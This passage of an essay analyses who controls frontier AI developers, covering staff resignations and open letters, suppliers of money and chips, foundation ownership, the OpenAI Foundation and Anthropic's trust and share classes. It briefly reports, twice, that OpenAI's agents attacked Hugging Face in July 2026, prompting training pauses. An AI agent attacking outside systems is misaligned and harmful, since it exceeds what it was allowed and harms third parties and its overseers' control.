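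In early September, Jacob Coxon announced that he had resigned after three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Rai writes that he reportedly left about two months before his Anthropic shares were due to vest. Giving up that money made his warning more convincing than one from someone who had lost nothing.

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reports that, unusually, two senior colleagues who were staying at Anthropic publicly confirmed some of the researcher's claims. Evan Hubinger, who leads its work on alignment science, put the chance of AI killing all humans within ten years at more than 10 per cent, and said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, said that the most senior employees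 were the most worried.

This is the closest parallel to East Germany in 1989, because a public exit led people who remained to speak more openly. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge in public attention to AI risk in the following days. The chief executives of frontier developers also called for a slowdown. But neither Hubinger nor Marks threatened to leave or asked Anthropic's directors to overrule its managers.

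More people left in the autumn, including David Robinson, who had worked on safety at OpenAI. He resigned over what he called its broken culture and argued that companies should adopt safeguards like those in aviation and nuclear power, according to Business Today's *‘Not nearly careful enough’*.

### Staff letters

Employees have occasionally forced a company to give something up. In 2018 several thousand people at Google signed a letter against Project Maven, a contract to help the US military analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google announced that it would not renew the contract and published principles that ruled out work on weapons, a rule it dropped in February 2025. The staff had made one clear demand, about a contract that was small compared with Google's revenue.

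In early 2026, nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees signed *We Will Not Be Divided*, which urged both companies to resist pressure from the US military to loosen limits on how their models could be used. The Pentagon had penalised Anthropic for refusing to allow its models to be used for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits* reports that OpenAI and Google were said to be negotiating for the work Anthropic had turned down. The signatories were therefore trying to stop their employers from profiting by accepting terms a rival had refused.

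*Pacing the Frontier*, which appeared on 28 July 2026, had more signatories and asked less of their employers. The signatories wrote that AI could soon automate AI research, that progress might then outrun human control, and that no company or country could easily slow down alone. They asked the US government to back international work on the technology and rules that would let the world control the pace of automated AI development. A copy of the list from the first day (akrolsmir, 2026) has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. Of the 1,134, Anthropic employed 533, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62.

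Company leaders also signed the letter. A slightly later version of the list on the letter's site, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), includes Dario Amodei, four of Anthropic's other co-founders, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Gold (2026) reports in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that OpenAI and Anthropic issued statements of support.

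The letter is poor evidence that staff can restrain executives. Its signatories did not threaten to leave, and Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, notes that they did not ask any company to slow down at that point. But the letter did let more than a thousand people learn that their competitors' staff shared their worry, and in the game, information about what others think can matter as much as a job offer. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder then at Thinking Machines, signed partly to establish that kind of "common knowledge".

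Companies did make some changes afterwards. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) credits Anthropic with letting in external evaluators, delaying its next large training run and moving a substantial number of researchers from capabilities to safety. Shaya Zarkesh led a research infrastructure team at Anthropic until he resigned in about August. He now doubts that the company does more good than harm, so he had little reason to flatter it. He also welcomes OpenAI's decision to publish figures on how well its models predict text, which rivals could use to check one another's progress.

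It is unclear how much of this the staff caused, because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face earlier in July, and both companies paused some training while they investigated what their models had done. The pauses did not stop development. OpenAI told reporters that on 28 August, a month after the letter, it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than its best public one. Coxon, who had signed the letter, resigned less than two weeks later.

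### Why staff have restored an executive but rarely restrained one

In November 2023, OpenAI's staff had a single demand that the board could grant the same day. By contrast, people who want to restrain an executive have to agree on how much the company should slow down, for how long, and who would verify it. The signatories of July 2026 did not agree on this. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that survival depended on coordinating to slow the race. Peter Wildeford, an AI policy specialist who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that they wanted the option of a pause rather than a pause itself.

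The jobs available to staff also make threats to leave better suited to restoring an executive than to slowing the industry. Microsoft offered OpenAI's staff the chance to continue the same work under the same leader. No employer can make an equivalent offer to a researcher who wants the whole industry to slow down. If she moves to a rival, she helps it go faster, and if she goes to METR, her old company can hire someone else. Axios compares the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each would be safer if all slowed down but loses by slowing alone. Employees who threatened to leave one company unless it slowed down would be asking it to accept that loss.

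Employees also have a financial reason to oppose restraint. Altman's return protected the value of their shares, while a long slowdown would probably reduce it. But money cannot be the whole explanation, because Coxon and Kokotajlo were both prepared to give up large sums.

Staff's belief in their own company may matter more at Anthropic. Coxon said its staff understood the risks well but were "locked in a race to get there first", because they thought no rival would behave as responsibly. Zarkesh describes the same reasoning from the inside. If you think your company is the most careful, you feel a duty to keep it ahead, and almost any sacrifice that would let a rival overtake it seems wrong. He found it deeply unsettling to think that his own work might have done harm, and he did not see how much he had been rationalising until he left. The officials Hirschman described stayed in government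 for much the same reason.

He also writes that few people leave Anthropic, so few of his former colleagues have had the same change of view. Both he and Coxon had already decided to leave when they spoke out, which limits what we can learn from their accounts about people who examined the same doubts and had good reasons to stay.

Leadership is probably the most important difference. In 2023 Murati and other executives were on the staff's side, Altman was ready to lead the new group, and Nadella was ready to pay for it. Staff who oppose their chief executive must organise without the people who usually organise them. They may also fear for their jobs, as suggested by the 267 signatures that were anonymous even on a letter the chief executives supported.

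The events of 2023 are therefore weaker evidence of staff power than they first appear. Employees could defeat the board because executives and a large investor helped them act together. Rajan and Zingales's account of Saatchi & Saatchi has a similar implication, since the colleagues and clients who left were valuable to the new agency partly because they were used to working with its founder. If OpenAI's staff had wanted Altman removed and the board had wanted to keep him, they could still have resigned, but would probably have been much less likely to win.

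A conditional pledge could solve part of the problem. Researchers at several developers could each promise to stop work on a particular kind of training if, for example, 60 per cent of their counterparts made the same promise. Nobody would have to act alone, and no company would fall behind the others that took part. The researchers would still need a demand precise enough to check. They may also not have long to organise, because their threat to stop work will weaken as AI systems do more of the research.

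## The view that suppliers of money and computing power decide

Few companies have enough spare chips for researchers who leave a frontier developer. Executives and staff may therefore be able to defeat the people with formal authority only when someone with money and chips takes their side, as Microsoft did in November 2023. Microsoft owned the servers OpenAI used and had a licence to its technology. That month, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told the journalist Kara Swisher that if OpenAI disappeared, Microsoft had the people, computing power, data and legal rights to carry on.

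### Power over people who need the machines

The economists Hart and Moore, in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (1990), treat ownership as the right to keep other people from using an asset. This gives the owner some power over anyone who needs the asset to be productive. In *The Firm as a Collection of Assets* (1991), Moore explains that this power matters because nobody can buy or sell another person's skill, and controlling equipment is a way to influence the people who work with it.

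Hart and Moore give the example of a chef on a luxury yacht. He can spend 100 to learn a cuisine that would be worth 240 to a tycoon, the only possible customer. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef will later have to share the 240 with both the skipper and the tycoon. He expects to get only 80, so he does not learn the cuisine. If the tycoon owns the yacht, the chef has to share only with the tycoon, because the skipper is easy to replace. He then expects 120, which gives him a reason to learn it.

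An advertising executive like Maurice Saatchi needs little equipment beyond an office. Anthropic, by contrast, spent more on computing in the first half of 2026 than the $7.3 billion it spent in all of 2025, according to *Wall Street Journal* figures that Mowshowitz quotes. Its spending in that half-year came to at least about $1.4 million for each of the roughly 5,300 people it employed by September.

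Famous researchers can still raise a lot of money. According to press reports, Sutskever's new company raised about $3 billion within a year of his leaving OpenAI, and Murati's raised $2 billion. Investors were competing to back them, which suggests that scarce researchers have power over investors too. But neither sum would have paid for half a year of computing at Anthropic's 2026 rate of spending.

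Hart and Moore's theory also shows why a cloud company, which rents out computing power, has only crude control over an AI developer. A firm's owner can dismiss particular workers, but someone who does business with the firm can only stop dealing with all of it. Google can replace the head of DeepMind because it owns DeepMind. Microsoft could have cut off OpenAI's servers, but that would not have let it remove one executive and keep the rest, and it would have damaged Microsoft's own investment.

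The owner of a computing cluster is usually a company with its own managers. In *The Firm as a Subeconomy*, Bengt Holmstrom objected that Hart and Moore's model, taken literally, explains why individuals own assets but not why firms do. The objection matters in the OpenAI case because Nadella, an agent of Microsoft's shareholders, decided how to use Microsoft's position.

### Dependence on outside suppliers

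Pfeffer and Salancik (1978), in *The External Control of Organizations*, studied how outsiders influence organisations that depend on them. Jaquette's *Resource Dependence Theory Part I, Emerson's Theory of Power* lists the three conditions that Pfeffer and Salancik thought made an organisation dependent on a supplier: the organisation needs the resource to keep operating, the supplier can choose whether to provide it, and there are few other sources. Every firm needs electricity, for instance, but the electricity company has little power over its customers because it can't simply refuse to serve them.

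OpenAI met these conditions fairly well in 2023. Altman had told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be effectively paralysed if Microsoft cut off access to its servers. OpenAI's contract presumably limited Microsoft's ability to do this, but OpenAI would soon need more computing power than any existing contract provided. A supplier has the most power over a developer when the developer is negotiating for its next cluster.

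A supplier and its customer can depend on each other. *Resource Dependence Theory* (Davis and Cobb, 2009) gives the example of General Motors, which could not easily buy car bodies from anyone but Fisher Body, while Fisher had hardly any other customers as large. Microsoft likewise needed OpenAI's models for its own products in 2023, so it had a strong reason to keep OpenAI from collapsing.

Pfeffer and Salancik also saw the choice of executives as a way for outsiders to influence an organisation. An executive who can secure scarce money or equipment gains power inside the organisation, and one who can't may be replaced. Altman's relationship with Nadella therefore mattered even while Microsoft had no vote on the board.

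Davis and Cobb point out that much of the early evidence for the theory compared whole industries, so it is of little use for predicting what a particular firm will do. The theory also predicted that companies would win over important suppliers by giving them seats on the board, but by the 1990s this was rare, partly because a director owes loyalty to the company and not to the supplier. Microsoft gave up its observer seat on OpenAI's board in July 2024, and the two companies continued to do business.

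### Amoral drift

Suppliers and investors might change a company's aims without trying to remove anyone. Hart and Zingales (2016), in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, call the tendency of public companies to abandon social aims "amoral drift".

Suppose a company can make $100 without polluting, or $150 while causing $60 of damage. A shareholder who gives the damage a weight of λ compared with profit will vote for the clean option if 60λ is more than 50, so λ must be above five sixths. Suppose most shareholders would vote that way. A buyer who cares only about money can still get control:

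1. He offers $120 for the whole company, which is worth $100 while it stays clean. He says that if he gets a majority, he will force everyone else to sell at a price equivalent to $110.
2. Each shareholder owns too little to affect the result, so she does not feel responsible for it. If she expects the bid to succeed, selling now gets her the higher price. If she expects it to fail, she can sell now and buy back more cheaply.
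3. The shareholders sell. The buyer switches to the dirty option and makes $30.

Nobody has the same incentive to buy a dirty company and clean it up, because they would pay $150 for a company that would then earn $100. Directors who want to keep control may choose the dirty option themselves before anyone makes a bid.

Hart and Zingales accept that such takeovers are now difficult in the United States. Poison pills in effect force a bidder to win a vote, and the law makes it hard to pay the last sellers much less than earlier ones. They think some drift may continue because directors wrongly believe they have a duty to maximise share value.

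OpenAI and Anthropic designed their structures to resist pressure from shareholders. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 *Harvard Law Review* chapter, argues that they should have guarded instead against "superstakeholders", the employees and suppliers who are paid partly in shares. Start-ups pay this way because they have little cash. Someone paid only a salary or a fee mainly wants the company to survive, whereas someone with shares gains more if a risky strategy succeeds. Unlike ordinary shareholders, superstakeholders can also cripple the company by withdrawing their work or their servers.

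The chapter predicts that both companies will probably drift towards profit despite the bodies meant to protect their missions, and that becoming a public benefit corporation would not prevent it. One remedy it considers is to tie the number of shares employees receive to safety results, perhaps judged by a body like Anthropic's trust. Another is cheap debt that turns into shares if the founders abandon the mission, which would dilute everyone else's holdings. The chapter concedes that few investors may want to buy such debt.

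The predicted drift could occur without pressure from suppliers. The chapter raises the possibility that OpenAI's founders were never firmly committed to safety, in which case they needed no pressure to pursue growth. Competition could also produce the drift. Hart and Zingales describe a firm whose only rival uses a cheaper, dirty technology. If the firm stays clean, it may lose the whole market and leave the rival to do even more damage. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as claiming that the company will lose to rivals unless it uses AI to speed up its own research. Anthropic would face that problem even if none of its suppliers owned shares.

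There is also some evidence against the prediction. In early 2026, Anthropic accepted a penalty from the Pentagon rather than loosen its limits on military use, even though Amazon and Google already had large stakes in it. One refusal does not rule out a slow drift, but a prediction with no date is hard to disprove. Better evidence against it would be a case in which a mission body blocked a profitable release over a major supplier's objections and the developer kept that supplier.

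### Money that depended on OpenAI's restructuring

Investors put conditions on OpenAI's funding in 2024 and 2025. In October 2024, OpenAI raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion. According to press reports, the investors could ask for their money back, or turn it into debt, if OpenAI did not become a more conventional for-profit company within two years. In March 2025, OpenAI announced a round of up to $40 billion led by the Japanese group SoftBank. SoftBank disclosed that the total could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year.

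OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025, about two months before SoftBank's deadline, on which up to $20 billion depended. It had also needed Microsoft's approval, according to TechYes' *Openai microsoft renegotiate contract* (2026). The investors therefore had influence over OpenAI's legal form.

The investors did not need the nonprofit to lose control. OpenAI proposed ending the nonprofit's control in December 2024 but dropped the idea in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, and SoftBank still paid. Altman also wanted the restructuring, so the episode cannot show whether investors would have prevailed over him. The deadline may even have helped him, since he could tell directors and regulators that delay would cost the company billions.

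### Microsoft's rights from 2019 to 2026

Microsoft's legal rights over OpenAI's business have shrunk as OpenAI has found other suppliers. The table draws on the companies' earlier announcements and on the terms in Microsoft (2025) and Microsoft (2026).

| Date | What changed |
|---|---|
| July 2019 | Microsoft invested $1 billion and became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider |
| January 2023 | Microsoft agreed to invest about $10 billion more and remained the exclusive provider |
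| January 2025 | For new capacity, Microsoft's exclusivity became a right of first refusal, meaning a chance to provide the capacity before OpenAI went elsewhere |
| October 2025 | Microsoft held about 27%, worth some $135 billion, and extended its licence to 2032; OpenAI promised to buy a further $250 billion of cloud services; Microsoft lost its right of first refusal |
| April 2026 | Microsoft's licence became non-exclusive; OpenAI could sell its products through any cloud company; OpenAI's payments to Microsoft were to end in 2030 and became subject to a cap |

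HotHardware's *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* puts Microsoft's total investment since 2019 at around $13.8 billion. OpenAI pays Microsoft 20 per cent of its revenue, now capped at a total of $38 billion. The same article estimates that the cap will save OpenAI $97 billion compared with uncapped payments.

Amazon's part in the 2026 negotiations shows how a second supplier can weaken the first. Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, and OpenAI planned to use two gigawatts of Amazon's Trainium chips. The Decoder, citing The Information, reports that Microsoft worried that selling OpenAI's products through Amazon would break its own contract with OpenAI. Directions on Microsoft (2026) reports that Microsoft hinted at a dispute but took no legal action. Altman and Nadella reportedly negotiated the new terms themselves, and Microsoft gave up its exclusivity.

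OpenAI's board also gave up its strongest contractual threat against Microsoft, the company's largest supplier, even as the company became less dependent on it. Before October 2025, Microsoft's rights to new technology would have ended once OpenAI achieved AGI, and the board would have decided when that had happened. The October agreement gave an independent panel the job of verifying any such claim, and since April 2026 neither the licence nor the payments have depended on AGI.

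Microsoft also became less dependent on OpenAI. In 2026 it released seven of its own models, including MAI-Thinking-1, which it trained without using OpenAI's models. If OpenAI's board dismissed Altman now, Microsoft would have less need to intervene, and if it did intervene, OpenAI would have more alternative suppliers of money and computing power.

Executives and staff had begun to turn against the dismissal before Microsoft made its offer, so Microsoft did not start the revolt of November 2023. Its offer did make the staff's threat much stronger.

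### Anthropic's suppliers

Amazon invested $8 billion in Anthropic between 2023 and 2025 through convertible notes, loans that can turn into shares. According to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, the notes are becoming non-voting preferred shares, and Amazon has an option to invest up to $5 billion more. Amazon has also agreed to a credit facility that becomes available as Amazon delivers computing power, so it is partly financing its own customer.

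Outside estimates put Amazon's stake in Anthropic in the mid-to-high teens of percent. Fortune (2026) calculated that this stake was worth between $135 billion and $160 billion when Anthropic was valued at $965 billion. Amazon recorded $16.8 billion in pre-tax gains from it in the first quarter of 2026. Amazon fits the term "superstakeholder" well, although it can't vote for directors. Mowshowitz reports that Amazon and Google both receive Class N shares, which carry no vote unless someone else buys them.

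Anthropic's contracts may put more pressure on it than its shareholders do. According to the *Wall Street Journal* report that Mowshowitz quotes, Anthropic owes around $450 billion for cloud computing over the next seven to ten years, and it can't cancel most of the agreements. Besides the $110 billion for Amazon, it must pay Google $111 billion and Microsoft $31 billion regardless of how much computing it uses.

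Spread evenly, $450 billion would be between $45 billion and $64 billion a year. Anthropic's revenue was $35 billion in the year to September 2026, although its latest quarterly revenue, $16.8 billion, equals about $67 billion a year. A company with bills this large has to keep selling more, even if no supplier mentions its mission. Anthropic's trustees would find it hard to reverse the resulting drift from the mission, since new directors would inherit the same contracts. But Anthropic's managers chose to sign those contracts, so this is also a case of executives binding the company's future directors.

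### Several suppliers and a large reserve of cash

How much a developer with several suppliers depends on any one of them varies with how many it needs at once. Hart and Moore divide gains using the Shapley value, which gives each party its average contribution over every order in which the parties could join. If a developer has n suppliers of equal size and needs m of them, its share of the gains is (n + 1 − m)/(n + 1).

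| Suppliers available | Suppliers needed | Developer gets | Each supplier gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 120 | 120 |
| 3 | 1 | 180 | 20 |
| 3 | 2 | 120 | 40 |
| 3 | 3 | 60 | 60 |

Three suppliers have little power over a developer if each could do the whole job. If the developer needs all three, any one of them can hold up the work, and the developer is worse off than it would be with a single supplier. OpenAI gained an alternative to Microsoft when it moved to Amazon, but it also needed more computing power than before. Anthropic buys from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, SpaceX and several smaller companies, probably in part because none of them could supply everything it wants.

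Some of these suppliers also have a stake in competitors of the developers they supply. Google and SpaceX sell computing power to Anthropic while developing competing models, and Amazon planned to invest in OpenAI while owning a large part of Anthropic. A supplier with a stake in two rival developers loses less by abandoning one of them, so its threats to do so are more believable.

Cash gives a developer more protection from investors than from suppliers of chips. At the end of June 2026, Anthropic had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, out of $141.1 billion it had raised since its founding. The cash would cover the $450 billion of cloud bills for between two and three years if the bills were spread evenly and the company earned nothing. Its directors could therefore ignore an investor who threatened to withhold money, but they could not use the cash to replace a large cluster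 at once. One of Anthropic's leases, for about 401 megawatts in Kentucky, will not deliver its capacity until 2027 and 2028.

The cash and contracts belong to the company, so they would stay there if executives or researchers left. If Anthropic's directors dismissed Dario Amodei, supporters who left with him would need computing power that the cloud companies had largely promised to others, including Anthropic. The suppliers would also have less reason to help the departing team than Microsoft had in 2023, because Anthropic would still owe them most of the money.

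## The view that a well-built trust or foundation can hold its ground

A mission body may lose a contest with management because it was badly designed. OpenAI's directors in 2023 depended on executives for information and had no replacement for the chief executive whom the staff would accept. Some European foundations, by contrast, have controlled large companies for most of a century, through many changes of chief executive.

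### Foundations that own companies

In a foundation-owned company, the controlling shareholder is a foundation that received its shares as an irrevocable gift, usually from the company's founder. The Novo Nordisk Foundation holds about 28 per cent of the capital of the Danish drug maker Novo Nordisk but about 77 per cent of the votes, because its shares carry extra votes. The Carlsberg Foundation controls the brewer Carlsberg in a similar way.

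Bosch, the German engineering group, separates votes from money almost completely. A charitable foundation owns about 94 per cent of the capital but has no votes, while a separate trust company has about 93 per cent of the votes and hardly any of the capital. Bosch has worked roughly like this since the 1960s, so there is a durable precedent for Anthropic's trust, which elects directors but has no right to profits. But the people who run Bosch's trust company include former Bosch managers, who know the business much better than most outside trustees would.

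Steen Thomsen, an economist at Copenhagen Business School, has studied foundation-owned companies since the 1990s. In *Foundation Ownership and Economic Performance* (1996), he compared types of ownership among Denmark's 300 largest companies and found the foundation-owned ones about as profitable as the others. He and three colleagues later found in *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018) that Danish foundation-owned companies borrowed less, replaced their managers less often and survived longer. They survive longer partly because nobody can buy such a company against the foundation's wishes. The low turnover of managers could reflect patience or weak supervision.

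*Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership* (2013), by Henry Hansmann and Thomsen, examines why some foundations do better than others, using data on 113 Danish foundation-owned companies from 2003 to 2008. Hansmann and Thomsen measured how separate each foundation's board was from the company it owned, for example by whether it had few members in common with the company's board. Companies performed better when the boards were more separate. Hansmann and Thomsen suggest that a separate board judges the company as an outside owner would, while a board full of the company's own directors has to judge its own work. The causation may partly run the other way, if successful companies can more easily afford two separate boards.

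A foundation can also prevail in a dispute with a company's board. In May 2025, after Novo Nordisk's share price had more than halved in a year, the company announced that its chief executive, Lars Fruergaard Jørgensen, would leave. In October, the chair and six other independent directors said they would also leave, because they could not agree with the foundation on who should sit on the board. The foundation used its votes to install its own chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, as chair of the company. He had been Novo Nordisk's chief executive for 16 years and already knew the business.

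The Novo Nordisk case is good evidence that a body with no owners can remove the people who run a company, but much weaker evidence that it can make a company give up profit. The foundation wanted Novo Nordisk to compete better in obesity drugs, and other shareholders could see from the share price that something had gone wrong. By contrast, a board that dismissed an AI developer's chief executive over safety would probably do so while the company was growing fast.

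Most of the companies in these studies were also mature when the foundations received them, and founders may be more willing to give away a business that can fund itself. Raising money to expand can strain foundation ownership. The Carlsberg Foundation's charter once required it to own more than half of Carlsberg's capital. In 2007 the foundation lowered the minimum to a quarter while keeping a majority of the votes. The next year Carlsberg sold about 30 billion kroner of new shares to help pay for a takeover. Anthropic's trust avoids this problem because its one share elects the same number of directors however much stock the company sells.

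### What happened at Ben & Jerry's

Some lawyers think a mission body with secure powers is the greater danger. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, examine what they call self-appointed mission guardians, people who choose their own successors and can override investors for the sake of a mission. They agree that guardians may do too little, but add that guardians may also do too much, because they neither answer to investors nor gain when the company does well.

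Their main example is the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it agreed to an independent board that would choose its own members and could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's "social mission". The two sides settled their disagreements in private for about 20 years. In July 2021 the independent directors announced, over Unilever's objections, that Ben & Jerry's would not renew the licence of its Israeli manufacturer. Several American states sold their investments in Unilever, an activist investor intervened, and the directors and Unilever went to court.

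In 2022 Unilever gave the Israeli manufacturer of Ben & Jerry's what it needed to keep selling the ice cream permanently in Israel and the territories Israel controls. Ben & Jerry's independent directors had considered those sales inconsistent with the company's mission. A federal judge refused their request to block the transfer, and they later settled. Fried and Reiter call this "double trouble" because the directors hurt investors and also brought about the opposite of what they wanted. They cite the billions that Unilever lost in market value and its chief executive's resignation.

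Ben & Jerry's can't account for all of Unilever's loss, because Unilever's failed attempt to buy GSK's consumer health business for £50 billion early in 2022 also angered shareholders and pushed down the share price. The Ben & Jerry's directors were also in a weaker position than the Novo Nordisk Foundation, which has the votes itself. They had a contract that let them decide certain questions, but Unilever owned the company and could sell the Israeli business.

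Fried and Reiter treat OpenAI in 2023 as the second case of double trouble. The directors nearly wiped out the investors, and afterwards several leading researchers left to found competitors, which may have made OpenAI less safe. Whether it did depends on what would have happened if the directors had done nothing, which is very uncertain. Murati, one of the researchers Fried and Reiter mention, had campaigned for Altman's return.

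Fried and Reiter see more danger at OpenAI than at Anthropic because OpenAI's investors cannot remove the guardians. The Foundation chooses the company's directors, and it can veto major transactions and block company actions that affect safety and security. At Anthropic, a large enough majority of stockholders could end the trust and remove the directors it had chosen. Fried and Reiter call this power a "kill switch" and expect it to deter the trustees from provoking a crisis. Their comparison predates the voting structure that Anthropic adopted for its public offering.

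### What a kill switch costs the mission

Trustees who can lose their powers have to choose their fights. As an illustration, suppose they are considering an action worth M to the mission, and that their future influence is worth F. There is a probability p that stockholders respond by ending the trust and reversing the action. The trustees should act only if

(1 − p)M > pF

which means that p must be below M/(M + F). If M is 10 and F is 50, they should act only if the chance of losing the trust is under 16.7 per cent. If M is 50, they can accept anything up to an even chance.

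The probability p will usually rise with the cost to investors. A trust in this position can insist on precautions that cost investors little, because few stockholders would organise against them, but it may be unable to insist on a long delay to a profitable model. A trustee who thought the next decision was the last one that mattered would set F close to zero and act anyway, but trustees who keep waiting for a more important occasion may never act.

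A kill switch also has some value to the mission, because investors are more willing to put money into the company if they have a remedy against incompetent trustees. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by Anthropic's lawyers, presents the power partly as a way to correct mistakes in an untried design. Under the terms it describes, the stockholder majority needed to change the trust without its consent rises as the trust gains the right to elect more directors.

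### How two attorneys general changed OpenAI's plan

Nobody owns a charity, so in the United States the state attorneys general supervise charities on the public's behalf. They can sue if a charity's directors abandon its purpose or transfer its property for too little. OpenAI's nonprofit was incorporated in Delaware and had its offices in California, and its control over the commercial business was among its most valuable assets. So when OpenAI proposed in December 2024 to end that control, the attorneys general of both states had grounds to object.

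An open letter of April 2025, *Not for Private Gain*, urged the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop OpenAI's restructuring. Weiss notes in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* that the signatories included leading AI researchers and three Nobel laureates. The following month, OpenAI dropped the idea of ending the nonprofit's control.

On 28 October 2025, Kathy Jennings of Delaware and Rob Bonta of California announced that they would not oppose a revised plan, on several conditions. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint and remove every director of the company. On safety and security, the company's directors had to consider the mission and not investors' interests. Zico Kolter, who chairs the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, could attend the company's board meetings but not serve on the board. OpenAI also had to tell Delaware in advance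 about significant governance changes.

The episode supports the idea that good design matters, but the strongest part of the design was outside the company. OpenAI's own board proposed the plan that would have ended the nonprofit's control, and public officials with a legal right to sue preserved that control. Danish foundations also answer to a public authority, which can remove board members who neglect their duties. Anthropic's trust is not a charity of this kind, and according to its lawyers' 2023 account, those entitled to enforce its terms were the company itself and large, long-standing stockholders.

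The protection could weaken. Fried told Fortune (2026) that he would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify the agreement if its structure made it hard to sell shares at a reasonable price. Elections could also bring in new attorneys general who see the matter differently.

### The OpenAI Foundation and its safety committee

OpenAI's arrangement does poorly by the measure that Hansmann and Thomsen used, since only Kolter and Paul Christiano sit on the Foundation's board without also having a vote on the company's. Kolter was the only one until Christiano joined in September 2026. Ellen Aprill, a nonprofit law specialist, thinks the agreement with California protects the mission better than OpenAI's earlier proposals would have. But she told Stokel-Walker that for directors who serve on both boards, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

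One advantage of the overlap is that directors who attend the company's meetings learn more about it, and directors' ignorance was a large part of the problem in 2023. Kolter and Christiano's roles are a compromise between overlap and separation, since they can watch the company's board without sharing responsibility for its profits.

The Safety and Security Committee has the clearest power that any frontier developer has given to people outside management. It can require changes to safety procedures and halt a model's release, even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. Usually, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the risks and recommends safeguards, and Altman or someone he designates then decides whether the model is safe enough. If they approve it, the release goes ahead unless the committee intervenes, so its members need enough information, early enough, to object.

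Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the committee stopped anything in 2026. Aprill points out that a company does not have to disclose much, which makes its governance hard to judge from outside. OpenAI paused some training that year after its agents attacked Hugging Face, but it announced the pauses as company decisions, so they are not evidence that the committee overruled anyone. The committee might also have persuaded managers to delay a model without using its formal power, and an outsider could not easily distinguish this from a committee that had agreed to everything.

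### Anthropic's five classes of shares

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the company created the trust to give directors a reason to balance investors' interests against the public's when the company's decisions would have the widest consequences. The public offering of November 2026 added new groups of voters alongside the trust. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes of stock.

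| Class | Who holds it | What it can vote on | Right to profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders, staff and other investors | General matters, with one vote a share | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
| F | Founder LLC, which has one share | General matters, with 50.1% of all votes | No |
| T | The trust, which has one share | Electing and removing a majority of the directors | No |
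| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

General matters include electing the three directors whom the trust does not choose. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out that a majority of Founder LLC's seven members directs its vote, so any four of them control the 50.1 per cent. According to Financial Express, each founder's own Class A shares carry another 1.6 per cent of the total vote, which brings the seven to about 61.3 per cent if they all agree.

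If the founders can't reach a majority, Founder LLC's votes generally follow those of the Class A shareholders (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). With seven members, this would require someone to abstain, but it could easily happen once a founder had left. The table shows how a dispute with the trust might go.

| Founders' position | Founder LLC's vote | What could follow |
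|---|---|---|
| All seven oppose the trust | Against the trust | The founders keep three directors, and the trust's four can outvote them |
| Four support the trust, three oppose it | With the trust | The trust and the four founders can choose the whole board |
| Six remain and split evenly | Generally follows the Class A vote | Class A shareholders decide who fills the three seats |

The trust would therefore have a slim majority on the board against united founders if all its seats were filled, but they had not always been. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), notes that Jay Kreps, one of the trust's four directors, resigned in May 2026 and that the trust had not replaced him by early October. During those months, the trust had three of the six sitting directors. The charter then in force let the chief executive break a tie unless he had a conflict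 of interest. He would presumably have had one in a vote on his own dismissal, but a tied motion would still have failed for lack of a majority.

The trust also cannot give the company orders. The prospectus says that trustees do not manage the company's daily business or set its strategy. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen any explicit rule requiring managers to leave decisions about releasing dangerous models to the board. Before the offering, Anthropic had to notify the trust in advance of certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, but trustees who objected would have had to act through their directors.

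The trustees must have no financial interest in Anthropic, but the directors they elect can own its shares. Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix and Anthropic's lead independent director, has 9,410 restricted stock units. A charitable fund he set up considered buying up to $300 million of stock in the offering. The stock units are trivial for someone as rich as Hastings, and he could not spend the fund's gains on himself. Still, the directors who vote on business decisions are less independent than the trustees who elect them.

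### Who can end the trust's powers

The rules protecting the trust have been spread across several documents, not all of them public. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, an analysis of an earlier charter, found that changing the trust's powers in the charter required both a large stockholder vote and the approval of 75 per cent of the directors. Anthropic's board then had five members, so a change needed the approval of four, and any two of the three directors that the trust would eventually elect could have blocked it.

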